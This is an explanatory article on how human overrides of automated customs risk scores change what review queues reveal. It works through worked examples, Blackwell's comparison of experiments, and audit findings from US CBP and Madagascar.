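# How human overrides of automated triage affect what a review queue reveals

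## What are triage scores, review queues and overrides?

Many organisations receive more items than their staff can examine: import declarations, tax returns, food shipments, reports of possible child abuse. They often use an automated system to sort the items first. The system gives each item a triage score, a number or category for how likely the item is to need human examination. The score determines the item's lane, which is how it will be handled, such as full examination, a document check or immediate release. The items waiting for a person make up the review queue. In many of these systems, staff can also move an item to a different lane, a decision called an override.

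Customs screening is a useful example because it handles so many shipments. *Supply Chain Security* (2015), an audit by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that about 11.6 million cargo shipments a year reached the United States by sea between fiscal years 2009 and 2013. The scoring system rated fewer than 1% of them high risk.

### One declaration, from score to finding

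Suppose an importer declares a container of shoes. Customs software compares the declared goods, origin and value with stored risk profiles. A profile is a combination of warning signs, such as a certain product from a certain country. Under the Timor-Leste Customs Authority's *Application of Risk Management to the Clearance of Goods in Timor-Leste* (2019), officers should build each profile from at least three such signs where possible.

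Other systems add up points. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) checks incoming cargo against a set of weighted rules, and a shipment's score is the sum of the weights of the rules it triggers. In *Perspective on risk management systems for Customs administrations*, Thibedeau (2019), who heads a company that builds these systems, gives the example of a container that scores 163 points on eight warning signs, including a stop at a port with weak security and a post office box as the delivery address. Whether 163 is high depends on the threshold, the score above which an item is examined more closely. Someone has to choose the threshold, and a lower one means more work for the examiners.

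The lanes usually have colours. In Timor-Leste, a green-lane declaration gets no scrutiny. In the yellow lane, an officer checks the documents for tariff classification, origin and value. The red lane adds a physical examination of the goods, though sometimes of only part of the consignment. In the blue lane, customs releases the goods and checks the papers afterwards. The software picks some further declarations at random. The authority wants that random share as low as practicable, but large enough to deter cheats and to test whether its assessment of risk is right.

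If the shoes go to red, an officer compares the papers with the declaration, then opens the container and inspects the contents. The officer then fills in a form called the Inspection Act, either ticking "conform" or choosing an offence code and describing the problem. This entry, the recorded finding, is usually all that anyone at headquarters learns about the container.

### Four rates

Suppose 10,000 declarations arrive in a month and 200 of them have a real problem, such as an understated value. The score sends 1,000 declarations to the red lane, including 120 of the 200 with problems. Assume for now that officers find every problem in the declarations they check.

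- The base rate is the share of all items that are true problems: 200 of 10,000, or 2%.
- The hit rate is the share of examined items that turn out to be true problems: 120 of 1,000, or 12%.
- Sensitivity is the share of all true problems that the score catches: 120 of 200, or 60%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the score wrongly flags: 880 of 9,800, or about 9%.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless declarations that the score flags, not the share of examinations that find nothing. In this example the score flagged only 9% of harmless declarations, but 88% of examinations found nothing, because harmless declarations are so numerous that a small share of them fills most of the queue.

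Sensitivity and the false-positive rate can describe a reviewer or a whole queue as well as a score. If the officers are imperfect and catch only 90 of the 120 problems in front of them, their own sensitivity is 75%, and the recorded hit rate falls from 12% to 9%. The score and the officers together catch 90 of 200 problems, or 45%. A manager who sees only the 9% cannot tell whether the score is inaccurate or the officers are missing problems. The manager also cannot see the 80 problems that went to other lanes unless somebody examines some of those declarations too.

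### Routing and examining are different jobs

At US seaports, software puts every high-risk shipment on hold. An officer called a targeter then studies the shipping data and decides whether to keep the hold or waive the examination. If the hold stays, a separate enforcement team scans the container, unpacks it if the image shows an anomaly, and records the result.

Vanuatu Electronic Single Window's *Declaration Process Imports* (2017), a flowchart for importers and officials, shows a similar split. A lane officer checks the documents and calls in an examiner if the goods need a physical check. The examiner inspects the goods and reports to the lane officer, who reads the report before releasing anything. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Entry Screening Systems and Tools* describes PREDICT, a tool that ranks entries of food and other FDA-regulated products by risk and presents the riskier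 ones to a reviewer. The reviewer either lets a product proceed or assigns work to colleagues in the field.

Some services add a third job, writing the selection criteria. *Customs Modernization Handbook* (Holler, 2004), a guide for the US aid agency USAID, recommends a specialist team for this, which depends on the examining officers to send back their results.

An override can change how a shipment is routed or how it is examined. When a targeter waives a shipment, the enforcement team never sees it, and enough waivers will change how often the team encounters a real problem. An examiner can also change the outcome without changing the routing, by examining a shipment less carefully. The waiver should appear in the routing record, but the less careful examination will most likely be recorded as "conform".

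### Upward, downward, formal

An upward override moves a low-scoring item into closer examination. In Timor-Leste, a yellow-lane officer who doubts the documents should re-route the declaration to red. A downward override moves a high-scoring item out of examination, which US customs calls a waiver. The steps can be the same in both directions. In the Nepal Department of Customs' *NECAS Training Manual*, a guide to the country's customs software, the officer right-clicks on the declaration, picks the new colour and confirms.

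A formal override has an approved reason and leaves a record. CBP allows two kinds of waiver. A "standard exception" requires the shipment to fall into a category listed in CBP policy. An "articulable reason" requires the targeter to explain why the particular shipment is not high risk, and the port director or a deputy must agree. Officers in Timor-Leste must document their reasons for every re-routing and report them to a manager. Nepal's software logs which user did what and when, but this doesn't explain the officer's decision.

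Officers sometimes re-route a declaration only to release it, which can look like an override. In Vanuatu, they move it to green or blue once the checks are over, and officers in Nepal use the same menu to release goods. Such a declaration has already had the treatment its score assigned, so counting every move to green as a downward override would include ordinary releases.

Overriding also differs from "impact management", the EU's term for cutting the number of examinations to fit the staff. The European Court of Auditors' *Customs controls* (2021) treats the two separately. An analyst typically makes the cut while preparing a risk profile, so it affects a whole class of declarations before any of them arrives. An override concerns a single declaration for which the system has already recommended a control.

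### Informal overrides

An informal override lacks an approved reason or a record, and often both. In the simplest case, nobody examines a selected item. CBP's data include a category for high-risk shipments that officers neither examined nor waived, and the agency calls it a "gate out" when targeted cargo leaves a port without authorization or examination.

These cases are hard to find in the data, because a missing record is weak evidence of an override. GAO checked 40 shipments that CBP's data listed as neither examined nor waived, and found that only 2 fitted that description. Officers had examined or waived 12 others, but the record was faulty or the software had not linked it to the shipment. The remaining 26 had never been high-risk arrivals that needed a decision, because either the carrier had deleted the shipment or its score was not above the threshold when it arrived. The sample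 was small and not random, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

An officer may also carry out a nominal examination, which is an inspection in name only. GAO's *Cargo Imports* judged most of the physical examinations observed at two New York sites in the 1980s to be superficial. Inspectors usually looked at one or two packages, whatever the size of the shipment or the reason for examining it. This evidence is old, but similar allegations still arise. In a case that reached CESTAT, India's customs appeal tribunal, in 2025, the risk system had selected a urea consignment for 100% examination. The authorities alleged that a customs broker had obtained its release after an examination of only three containers.

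The third form is steering, in which an item stays in its lane but somebody arranges for a chosen colleague to handle it. At Madagascar's main port, Toamasina, official rules assign declarations to inspectors at random. Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2023) looked for departures from randomness in *Corruption in Customs*. According to the World Bank's *Five operational lessons from new research on corruption in customs*, by three of the same researchers, 10% of taxable declarations in 2015–17 were assigned in breach of the rules, with help from accomplices in the IT department. Because steered declarations stay in their lanes, a list of re-routed declarations would not reveal the scheme.

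All three forms work like downward overrides, since the item gets less scrutiny than its score warranted. Informal upward overrides are also possible, such as an unrecorded stop of a green-lane container. Such a stop would give officers a chance to delay the shipment, and Holler warns that the more of these chances officers have, the more likely it is that someone will expect a gratuity for speeding a shipment up.

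### Two signals

The score gives the reviewer a signal about an item before anyone has looked at it. Sometimes the signal is only a colour. In Nepal, the officer can also open a screen that shows the criteria used to select the declaration and instructions on what to check.

The queue's combined findings give the organisation a different signal. They are evidence of whether the declarations the score picks turn out to be bad, and of which goods, routes and traders cause trouble. The Timor-Leste Customs Authority reviews every risk profile within 90 days of switching it on, and amends or deletes profiles that produce negative results. Thibedeau's company has automated the same process, so that a seizure or a penalty raises the weights of the rules that led to the inspection, and an inspection that finds nothing lowers them.

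His 163-point container is a good test of that loop, though it is a vendor's illustration. The officers unload it completely and find nothing wrong with the cargo, but a closer look at the refrigeration unit reveals 61 kg of heroin or other opiates. Had they stopped at the cargo, the software would have logged a failed inspection and given less weight to eight warning signs that were all correct. The auditors of 1986 similarly complained that customs in New York carried out inspections in a way that made the results an unreliable guide to whether it should examine similar shipments.

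A reviewer's decision to follow or override the score's signal about an item determines whether that item contributes a finding to the queue's signal. A waived shipment contributes none, so the organisation does not learn whether the score was right about it. Steering can distort the queue's signal less obviously. The most corrupt inspectors in Toamasina collected more tax per declaration than their more honest colleagues because they received the most lucrative declarations through the scheme, so their records made them look like the better performers.

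### Why agencies allow overrides, and why they worry

The usual justification for overrides is that people know things the score does not take into account. Under India's Customs Manual, as reproduced by Tax Management India, officers must follow the risk system's instructions but may depart from them to address risks "not factored" into the system, if a senior officer approves beforehand and the reasons are recorded. A 2005 circular already contained much the same rule. US targeters draw on public records, other government databases and their knowledge of the local port. The World Customs Organization's *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Customs* (2025), which is not a formal position of that body, argues more broadly that officers understand context, such as geopolitics, and cope better than a model with events unlike anything in its training data.

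Scores can also rest on bad data. A shipment may score high because of a typing error, or because the shipper's name resembles one on a terrorist watch list. FDA reviewers can then correct the entry and run the screening again instead of overriding the score. The FDA expects the better data to improve later screening as well.

But people make mistakes and apply rules unevenly. CBP's policy listed the standard exceptions without defining them, so the four units that GAO visited had worked out their own definitions, and one unit might waive a shipment that another would hold. Bias and corruption are more serious worries. Holler recommended automated selection partly because it leaves individual officers less discretion, and overrides restore some of it. Even the World Customs Organization report, which favours human review, calls for a strong integrity policy alongside it.

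The European Court of Auditors found no specific guidance in the EU on when overriding is acceptable. The Brussels Times' *EU auditors* adds that officers can override without a superior's approval in most cases. The auditors agreed that overriding could be a corruption risk, though they had not investigated corruption and identified no cases. Override rates ranged from 2% to 60% across member states, according to IEU Monitoring. This range probably partly reflects differences in rules as well as cargo, but the rates alone don't establish that.

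Records of overrides can also be wrong. Of 40 shipments that CBP's data listed as waived, targeters had waived 28. Enforcement teams had examined three of the others without recording it, because staff at one unit were unsure who was supposed to record it. CBP also could not readily separate its two kinds of waiver in the data, so it had no good way to check whether targeters were using articulable reasons "judiciously", as its policy required.

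## How does an override change what the queue tells you?

An override can make a queue more or less informative, depending on which items the reviewer moves. In the earlier example of a month with 10,000 declarations, the score sent 1,000 to examination and caught 120 of the 200 problems. Suppose the other 9,000 go to a low lane that nobody examines. The 80 missed problems make up 0.9% of that lane.

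Suppose reviewers waive 200 of the high-scored declarations and send 200 low-scored ones to examination instead, so the queue still holds 1,000. Assume for the moment that every examination is accurate, that all problems are equally harmful, and that the office can examine exactly 1,000 declarations. Real offices don't meet these conditions, and relaxing them changes some of the results.

### Three swaps of the same size

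In an informed swap, the reviewers know something the score doesn't take into account. The 200 declarations they waive include 6 problems, and the 200 they bring in include 20. The queue now holds 120 − 6 + 20 = 134 problems.

In a random swap, the reviewers' choices are no better than chance. The declarations they waive have the queue's average problem rate of 12%, so the swap removes 24 problems. The ones they bring in have the low lane's average rate of 0.9%, so it adds about 2. The queue then contains 98 problems.

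In an adverse swap, the reviewers do worse than chance. Perhaps someone is paying them to release certain shipments, or smugglers have learned what reassures them. Here 40 problems leave the queue and 2 enter, so it ends up with 82.

| | No overrides | Informed | Random | Adverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the queue | 120 | 134 | 98 | 82 |
| Hit rate | 12% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 67% | 49% | 41% |
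| False-positive rate | 8.98% | 8.84% | 9.20% | 9.37% |
| Problem rate in the low lane | 0.89% | 0.73% | 1.13% | 1.31% |
| Likelihood ratio of being in the queue | 6.7 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 4.4 |

The likelihood ratio in the last row measures how strongly a declaration's presence in the queue suggests that it has a problem:

likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ false-positive rate

For the informed swap, this ratio is 0.67 ÷ 0.0884, or about 7.6, so a problem declaration is 7.6 times as likely to be in the queue as a harmless one. A ratio of 1 would mean the queue was no better than random selection. Finding the hit rate from the ratio also requires the odds of a problem before triage, which are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. Multiplying these odds by 7.6 gives odds of about 0.155 in the queue, or 134 problems to 866 harmless declarations.

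The likelihood ratio is useful because, unlike the hit rate, it doesn't depend on how common problems are. If the base rate doubled to 4% and the score kept its sensitivity and false-positive rate, the hit rate would rise from 12% to about 22%, but the likelihood ratio would still be 6.7. A manager who compared only the hit rates of two months could easily credit the reviewers for a rise caused by a change in the traffic.

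Reviewers who swapped a fifth of the queue at random lost 22 of its 120 problems, which is more than one might expect when nobody is trying to get anything past customs. The score was already much better than chance, so reviewers who ignore it lose problems from the queue.

### The displacement rule

The three results follow from the same arithmetic. Suppose the queue holds *H* declarations with problems. Reviewers remove *n* declarations, *a* of which have problems, and add *n* others, *b* of which have problems. The queue then holds *H* − *a* + *b* declarations with problems, which is more than *H* only if *b* is greater than *a*. Since both groups are the same size, a swap at fixed capacity helps only if the declarations added have a higher problem rate than those removed.

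The size of the queue and the total number of problems are fixed, so when *b* is greater than *a*, the hit rate, sensitivity and likelihood ratio all rise, and the problem rate in the low lane falls.

A swap adds problems to the queue only if the incoming declarations have a higher problem rate than the ones they displace. In the informed swap, the incoming declarations' rate of 10% is below the queue's average of 12%, but the swap still helps because the displaced declarations have a rate of only 3%. Reviewers can also be good at spotting problems in the low lane and still reduce the number of problems in the queue. Suppose they bring in declarations with the same 10% rate, about eleven times the low lane's average, but waive queued declarations at random. They gain 20 problems and lose 24, a net loss that an evaluation of only their upward overrides would miss.

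Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, use a similar exchange argument to choose a search order. They assume that exactly one item is bad and that the searcher knows each item's probability of being the bad one. If a less likely item comes just before a more likely one, swapping them reduces the average number of inspections needed, so the best order runs from most to least likely. The displacement rule only counts problems, so it doesn't need the assumption of a single bad item, but in practice nobody knows the true probabilities that both it and their model rely on.

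Timing is another difficulty. In one of their examples, customs has credible information that one of 5,000 containers on a ship holds illicit material. If officers can first set all the containers on the dock, they can open them in order of probability. If they have to decide about each container as it leaves the ship, they can't, and the search takes longer on average unless all the containers are equally likely to hold it. A targeter who handles declarations one at a time is in much the same position. Sending one more shipment to examination uses a slot that a later shipment might have had, and the targeter can't see which one.

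### How overrides distort the score's apparent hit rate

Overrides also affect what the organisation learns about the score. Suppose a manager wants to check the score's accuracy and looks up the findings for high-scored declarations. Officers examined only 800 of the 1,000, because the reviewers waived the rest. The apparent hit rate is the number of problems left among those 800:

- after the informed swap, 114 of 800, or 14.25%;
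- after the random swap, 96 of 800, or 12%;
- after the adverse swap, 80 of 800, or 10%.

The score is the same in all three cases, and officers would have found problems in 12% of the declarations it flagged if they had examined them all. The random swap leaves the estimate of that rate unbiased, although it does real harm to the queue. The informed swap makes the score look better than it is because reviewers have removed many of its false alarms, while the adverse swap makes it look worse because they have removed many of its correct flags.

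A manager who sees the apparent hit rate fall from 12% to 10% may conclude that the score is getting worse and that reviewers need more freedom to override it, even though the overrides caused the fall. Software that adjusts its own rules, like the system Thibedeau describes, could go wrong in a similar way. Adverse waivers would prevent seizures that would have counted in favor of good rules, and informed waivers would prevent fruitless inspections that would have counted against bad ones.

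The distortion can be much larger than in these examples. If the 200 waived declarations included none of the 120 problems, the apparent hit rate would be 15%, and if they included all of them, it would be zero. A manager who sees 80 findings in 800 examinations can conclude only that the true hit rate is between 8%, if all the waived declarations were harmless, and 28%, if none were. This is the selective labels problem, in which the truth is known only for items somebody chose to examine. The manager could narrow the range by examining a random sample of the waived declarations to estimate their problem rate, but not by examining more of the unwaived ones.

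The low lane has a similar problem. After the informed swap, officers find problems in 10% of the 200 low-scored declarations they examine. If the manager applied that rate to all 9,000, he or she would estimate that the low lane started with 900 problems instead of 80. Reviewers picked the 200 because they looked suspicious, so the rate among them is a poor guide to the rest.

### Why the original score should survive the override

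So far, the queue has been judged by the lane in which each declaration ended up. An organisation may also know the lane that the score originally assigned. Together, the score and the override divide the declarations into four groups, with these problem rates:

| Score and override | Declarations | Informed | Random | Adverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, kept in the queue | 800 | 14.25% | 12% | 10% |
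| High, waived | 200 | 3% | 12% | 20% |
| Low, brought in | 200 | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Low, left alone | 8,800 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

A database that stores only the final lane mixes the kept declarations with those brought in, and the waived declarations with the 8,800 that nobody touched. In the adverse case, this hides the worst 200 declarations of the month, one in five of which has a problem, in a lane where the average problem rate is 1.3%.

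Suppose a manager knows the rates in the table and can choose 1,000 declarations to examine. Using only the score, the manager finds 120 problems. Using only the final lane, the manager finds 134 after the informed swap, 98 after the random swap and 82 after the adverse swap. Using both the score and the override, the manager finds 134 after the informed swap and 120 after either of the others. The manager can ignore a useless override, and can even use an adverse one in reverse by treating a waiver as a sign of a problem. With time for only 200 examinations in the adverse case, the manager could pick the 200 waived declarations and find 40 problems, compared with an average of 24 from 200 random high-scored declarations and about 16 from 200 random declarations in the final queue.

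This reflects a general result in statistics. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) uses a definition from earlier work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. Under it, evidence source A is more informative than source B if a decision-maker with A can always achieve whatever is achievable with B, however serious the different mistakes are. Blackwell showed that A is more informative whenever someone could produce B from A by discarding detail or adding randomness. For questions with only two possible answers, such as "problem" or "harmless", he also proved the converse, that if A is more informative, B can be produced from A in this way.

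The degraded source is usually called a garbling. In *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) argue briefly that a garbling can't be the better choice, because anyone who has the original can garble it themselves and then decide exactly as they would with the garbled version. The argument doesn't depend on the base rate or the harms.

In triage, the score alone is a garbling of the pair (score, override), because anyone who has the pair can ignore the override. The pair therefore can't carry less information than the score alone, even if the reviewers are careless or corrupt. The final lane is also a garbling of the pair, because the score and override together determine it. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Multi-agent decision making*, that anything computed from several sources is a garbling of those sources kept separately,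 and they apply this to language models that reach an answer by voting or debate.

No such guarantee applies when we compare the final lane with the score. Once the lane has overwritten the score, nobody can recover the score from it. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* makes the same point about garblings in general, which cannot restore the information they discard. Whether the final lane is better or worse than the score depends on the reviewers. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) shows that for questions with two answers, such comparisons can be stated in terms of the two kinds of error, which here are false alarms and missed problems. The informed swap reduces both, so its final lane is better than the score's lane however the two errors are weighted, while the random and adverse swaps increase both.

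The data-processing inequality expresses the same idea as a quantity. Mutual information is the average amount by which a signal reduces uncertainty about the truth, measured in bits, and the inequality states that processing a signal cannot increase it. In the example, the amounts in thousandths of a bit per declaration are:

| What the organisation keeps | Informed | Random | Adverse |
|---|---|---|---|
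| Score alone | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Final lane alone | 28.3 | 14.6 | 9.8 |
| Score and override | 29.1 | 22.5 | 23.5 |

The numbers are small because problems are rare, which leaves little uncertainty about a typical declaration. Even after the informed swap, the final lane carries slightly less information than the pair, because it combines the declarations that reviewers brought in (10%) with the ones they kept (14.25%).

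The pair is more useful only to someone who knows roughly what each combination means. A manager who wrongly believes that every waiver is well founded will ignore the group with a 20% problem rate, so storing the override won't help. It is also risky to estimate what each combination means by treating the score and the reviewer's judgement as two separate opinions and multiplying their weights. Zhang and colleagues combine their models' answers in roughly this way, and point out that the calculation is exact only if the sources are independent given the truth, and overconfident if they overlap. A reviewer's judgement is unlikely to be independent of a score the reviewer has already seen. Measuring the problem rate directly in each of the four groups avoids the need to assume independence.

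### When some problems do more harm

Suppose 20 of the 200 problems are serious, such as hidden weapons, and the other 180 are minor, such as small undervaluations. The score catches 60% of each kind, so the queue starts with 12 serious problems and 108 minor ones. If the 6 problems that leave in the informed swap are all serious and the 20 that enter are all minor, the queue's overall sensitivity still rises from 60% to 67%, but its sensitivity to serious problems falls from 60% to 30%.

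The displacement rule should compare the problem rate multiplied by the average harm per problem, rather than the problem rate alone. In this case the swap helps only if a serious problem is less than 20 ÷ 6, or about 3.3, times as harmful as a minor one. Most people would consider a weapon far more than 3.3 times as harmful as a small undervaluation.

The argument for keeping the score and the override together still holds, because it applies to any set of harms. But the claim that the informed final lane is better than the score's lane at any cost fails, because it depended on there being only two answers, and now there are three: serious, minor and harmless. Rauh and colleagues give a mathematical example in which two signals are equally useful for answering a coarse question, but on a finer question one earns an expected payoff of 1/2 and the other only 3/8. An organisation that scores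 overrides only as "problem found" or "nothing found" is asking the coarse question, and may approve a swap that makes it worse at finding what it cares about most.

### When upward overrides make the queue longer

In many offices, reviewers can make an upward override without waiving another declaration, so the queue grows. If they add the same 200 declarations, with 20 problems among them, and waive nothing, the queue holds 1,200 declarations and 140 problems. Sensitivity rises from 60% to 70%, but the hit rate falls from 12% to 11.7% and the likelihood ratio from 6.7 to 6.5.

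These measures always moved together when the queue was fixed, but here they diverge. No statistic can settle which queue is better, because the longer one misses fewer problems but raises more false alarms. In Blackwell's terms, neither queue is more informative than the other. Mutual information would still rank one above the other, but QuantEcon warns that higher mutual information doesn't imply a better signal for every decision.

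The additional 200 examinations find 20 problems, so they are worthwhile if finding a problem is worth more than ten examinations. If the reviewers had chosen the 200 at random, they would have found about 2 problems, and finding each one would have to be worth more than a hundred examinations. The office should compare even good upward overrides with other uses of the same time. If it has time for 1,200 examinations, it could instead lower the threshold and examine the 200 declarations with the next-highest scores. The displacement rule then applies again, with those 200 as the displaced items.

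Waivers without replacements have the opposite effect. If reviewers waive the 200 declarations that contain 6 problems and don't replace them, the hit rate rises to 14.25% while sensitivity falls to 57%. That may be a sensible trade if the officers have more useful work to do. But judged by hit rate alone, almost any competent waiving looks like an improvement, however many problems it lets through.

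A queue can also grow while the staff stay the same. If officers have to fit 1,200 examinations into the time for 1,000, they may examine each shipment less thoroughly. The longer queue contains 140 problems, so they need to find at least 86% of them (120 ÷ 140) to match the original result. If their thoroughness falls in proportion to the time per examination, they will find 83%, or about 117, which is fewer than before even though the upward overrides were good ones.

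### When examinations miss problems

If officers miss the same share of problems everywhere, the displacement rule gives the same answer as before. If they catch 75%, as in the earlier example, the informed swap raises findings from 90 to about 100, a smaller gain than before.

The answer can change when some problems are harder to find than others. Suppose the 6 problems that the informed swap removed were obvious once someone opened the container, and officers would have found 90% of them. The swap then loses 5.4 findings. If the 20 incoming problems are subtle valuation frauds and officers detect only a quarter of them, the swap gains 5 findings, so the queue contains more problems but produces slightly fewer findings.

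Hoogstrate and Klaassen rank items by the probability of a problem multiplied by the chance of recognising it on inspection. When some problems would do more harm than others, they multiply by the harm as well. Their formula also covers repeated inspections, provided that each one has the same independent chance of recognising a problem. Each inspection that finds nothing lowers the chance that the item is bad, but not to zero.

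This can make re-examining one declaration more useful than examining another for the first time. After the informed swap, a high-scored declaration that stayed in the queue has a 14.25% chance of a problem. If officers detect 75% of problems and find nothing in this declaration, the chance is still about 4%. A second examination would then find a problem about 3% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a first examination of a declaration in the low lane. The 3% figure assumes that the two examinations are independent, which is generous because whatever hid the problem the first time may well hide it again. Even so, a "conform" entry on a high-scored shipment is weaker evidence of compliance than it appears.

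Imperfect examination also makes it hard to judge overrides by the recorded hit rate. Perfect examiners would record 98 findings after the random swap, and examiners who catch 73% of problems would record the same number after the informed swap, so both offices would report a hit rate of 9.8%. Overrides may affect how many problems examiners miss, because overrides change how often examiners see a problem.

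## What happened when customs officers overrode risk scores?

Whether overrides improve a review queue depends on how often the items they add and the items they remove have problems. Audits of US customs in 2010 and 2015 published neither rate, and mainly checked whether officers had followed procedure and kept records. Researchers in Madagascar could see what inspectors reported after changing a declaration's lane, but some of those inspectors were probably taking bribes. In early 2026, researchers in Pakistan began a trial that sends a random sample of declarations to full examination regardless of score, which should better show how many problems each lane contains.

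### How US officers waive an examination

CBP scores sea cargo before it leaves the foreign port. Carriers generally have to send the cargo manifest 24 hours before loading, and importers add ten more details, such as the country of origin. The scoring software, the Automated Targeting System, compares this information with intelligence and law enforcement records. A shipment is more likely to get a high score if it has a connection to a suspected terrorist or contains invalid information, and more likely to get a low one if the shipper belongs to CBP's trusted-trader programme.

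After the software puts a high-risk shipment on hold, CBP policy requires officers to check the cargo for radiation and scan it with X-rays or gamma rays. A targeter can waive this examination under a standard exception listed in the policy, or for a reason specific to the shipment that the targeter can articulate. CBP keeps the standard exceptions secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether the shipments they cover are low risk.

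A waived container usually gets some screening. By August 2014, more than 99% of containers arriving by sea passed through a radiation monitor before leaving the port, so a waived shipment mainly skips the scan and any unpacking that might follow. Targeters can also override scores upward by holding low- and medium-risk shipments at their discretion.

Officers examined most of the shipments the software held. GAO found that in fiscal years 2009 to 2013, they left under 10% of high-risk shipments unexamined, with or without a waiver. Since fewer than 1% of about 11.6 million shipments a year were high risk, that is fewer than 11,600 shipments a year. CBP considers the exact figures too sensitive to publish.

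### What auditors found in the US records

CBP's records did not reliably show which shipments targeters had waived. Of 40 shipments recorded as waived, targeters had actually waived 28. Enforcement teams had examined 3 of the others, 2 had been neither examined nor waived, and 7 had not been high-risk arrivals that needed a decision. The records of unexamined cargo were less accurate. Only 2 of 40 shipments recorded as neither examined nor waived belonged in that category.

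GAO took these nonrandom samples from four targeting units that appeared to waive an unusually large share of their cargo, so the samples don't give a national error rate. But GAO also found errors in CBP's full data for the five years. On average, 8% of the high-risk shipments recorded as waived and 48% of those recorded as neither examined nor waived had never needed a decision.

These included shipments that the carrier had deleted and some whose score rose above the threshold only after they arrived, when the importer filed the customs entry. The score can also fall at that stage, for instance if the entry shows that the importer is a trusted trader. An agency that stores only the latest score can therefore mistake an ordinary release for an override. To evaluate a targeter's decision, it needs the score from the time of that decision.

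Even accurate records would not show whether the waivers were wise. GAO's public report gives no problem rate for waived cargo, so readers cannot tell whether targeters were removing false alarms or releasing dangerous shipments. The auditors said only that the units' differing definitions might be causing them to waive some shipments they should have examined and examine others they could have waived. Units may also waive different shares of their cargo because they receive different kinds of shipment.

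The lack of common definitions persisted even though managers approved the waivers. All four units required approval for articulable reasons, as the policy demanded, and in practice required it for standard exceptions too. But some targeters recorded the reason under the wrong menu option because they didn't know about a 2007 memorandum that explained how to record it.

CBP's own checks were unlikely to reveal these errors. Port directors reviewed a sample of shipments, usually 10 to 20 for each question on a worksheet, and none of the three questions covered whether a waiver had been justified. Headquarters then calculated the national compliance rate as the share of worksheets with no breaches. Suppose 100 ports each check 20 shipments and seven ports find a breach. The compliance rate is 93% whether those seven ports each find breaches in one shipment (7 of 2,000 overall) or in all 20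 (140 of 2,000). CBP's actual rate was over 93% in two successive rounds, and the agency responded by checking every other year instead of every year.

An earlier audit, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Cargo Targeting and Examinations* (2010), did use a random sample. It covered 391 high-risk shipments that had arrived at seven ports between October 2006 and March 2008. For 57 of them, CBP couldn't produce adequate documents to show that officers had either examined the shipment or waived the examination. The auditors reported this as 17%, although 57 of 391 is about 15%. All but 9 of the 57 cases dated from before May 2007, when CBP changed its policy on reviewing high-risk shipments. The auditors saw this as a sign of improvement, but they had not designed the sample to test for it.

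CBP's explanations for the missing documents included corrupted software, scan images that it could no longer retrieve, and officers who had failed to record an examination or a waiver. Its policy required ports to keep images for only 30 days unless an examination led to a seizure or a similar event. The 57 cases therefore cannot all be counted as informal overrides. The audit also did not assess the quality of the inspections in the other 334 cases.

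The auditors noticed that officers decided for themselves how much of a shipment to unpack, instead of following the minimum percentages in a 1999 guide to finding narcotics. CBP had no updated national guide for physical examinations aimed at terrorist threats. Since CBP used past examination results to revise its scoring rules, uneven examinations could also affect future scores.

By May 2016, CBP had responded to GAO's 2015 audit with a new policy that set criteria for the exceptions and listed types of shipment that could never qualify. Supervisors had to approve articulable reasons within the recording software. The port checks covered more shipments and included a question about waivers. The software could also report how many high-risk shipments had arrived at each port, how many targeters had waived and how many had no recorded action. These changes should make it easier to see which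 shipments targeters waived and why. They would also help an agency examine a random sample of waived cargo, but GAO's account doesn't mention such a sample.

### How often inspectors in Madagascar upgrade a declaration

*Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?* (Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues, 2020) uses data on both lane changes and inspection findings at eight seaports in Madagascar. GasyNet, a public-private partnership that helps customs analyse risk, gives each declaration a score from 1 to 9 and recommends a lane. The customs service's risk unit then makes its own recommendation, sometimes with comments for the inspector.

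The inspector makes the final choice. She can upgrade a declaration from the yellow lane to the red one, where she has containers scanned, inspects the goods, or does both. In exceptional cases she can downgrade it from red to yellow. The researchers measured upgrades but did not include downgrades as an outcome, so their results mainly concern upward overrides.

Inspectors often upgraded declarations, especially when GasyNet had also issued "valuation advice", a detailed report on what the goods should be worth. GasyNet issues this advice for only about one declaration in twenty. The rates below exclude declarations already in the red lane, which inspectors can't upgrade.

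| Declarations | Upgraded to red |
|---|---|
| January 2016 to mid-October 2018, no valuation advice | 10.5% |
| January 2016 to mid-October 2018, with valuation advice | 49.1% |
| High-risk comparison group, October 2018 to February 2019, no valuation advice | 25.2% |
| High-risk comparison group, October 2018 to February 2019, with valuation advice | 64.1% |

GasyNet issues valuation advice for declarations that already look suspicious, and inspectors might have upgraded many of them anyway. The almost fivefold difference in upgrade rates between the first two rows therefore can't be assumed to be the effect of the advice. When the researchers adjusted for the score, the importer, the inspector, the type of goods and other differences, the gap shrank from 39 percentage points to 26. The adjustment could still miss warning signs that GasyNet saw but the data did not include.

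### What valuation advice changed

To deal with this problem, the researchers used an instrumental variable, one that affects whether a declaration receives advice but should not otherwise affect what the inspector does. Their instrument was the share of declarations that received advice among those with the same score at the same port in the same month. This share varied from month to month, so two similar declarations could have different chances of receiving advice.

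By this method, valuation advice raised the probability of a fraud finding by 21.7 percentage points. That is a large effect, since inspectors recorded fraud in 3.2% of declarations without advice, but the margin of error runs from about 7 to 37 points. Tax collected rose by 5.2%, scanning rose by 13 points, and clearance took about twice as long. The estimated effect on upgrades was 12 points, but the margin of error includes zero.

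The method would produce wrong results if inspectors were busier, or importers more honest, in the months when GasyNet issued more advice. The researchers adjusted for each inspector's workload and for how far the declared price fell below other importers' prices, and neither adjustment changed the results much.

Advice clearly increased fraud findings, but it is less clear that it did so by causing more upgrades. One likely reason is that undervaluation accounts for about two-thirds of recorded customs fraud in Madagascar, and opening or scanning a container doesn't show what the importer paid for the goods. Inspectors need evidence about prices, which they can use in either lane. International trade rules also favour accepting the invoice value, so a documented estimate gives inspectors grounds for insisting on a higher one.

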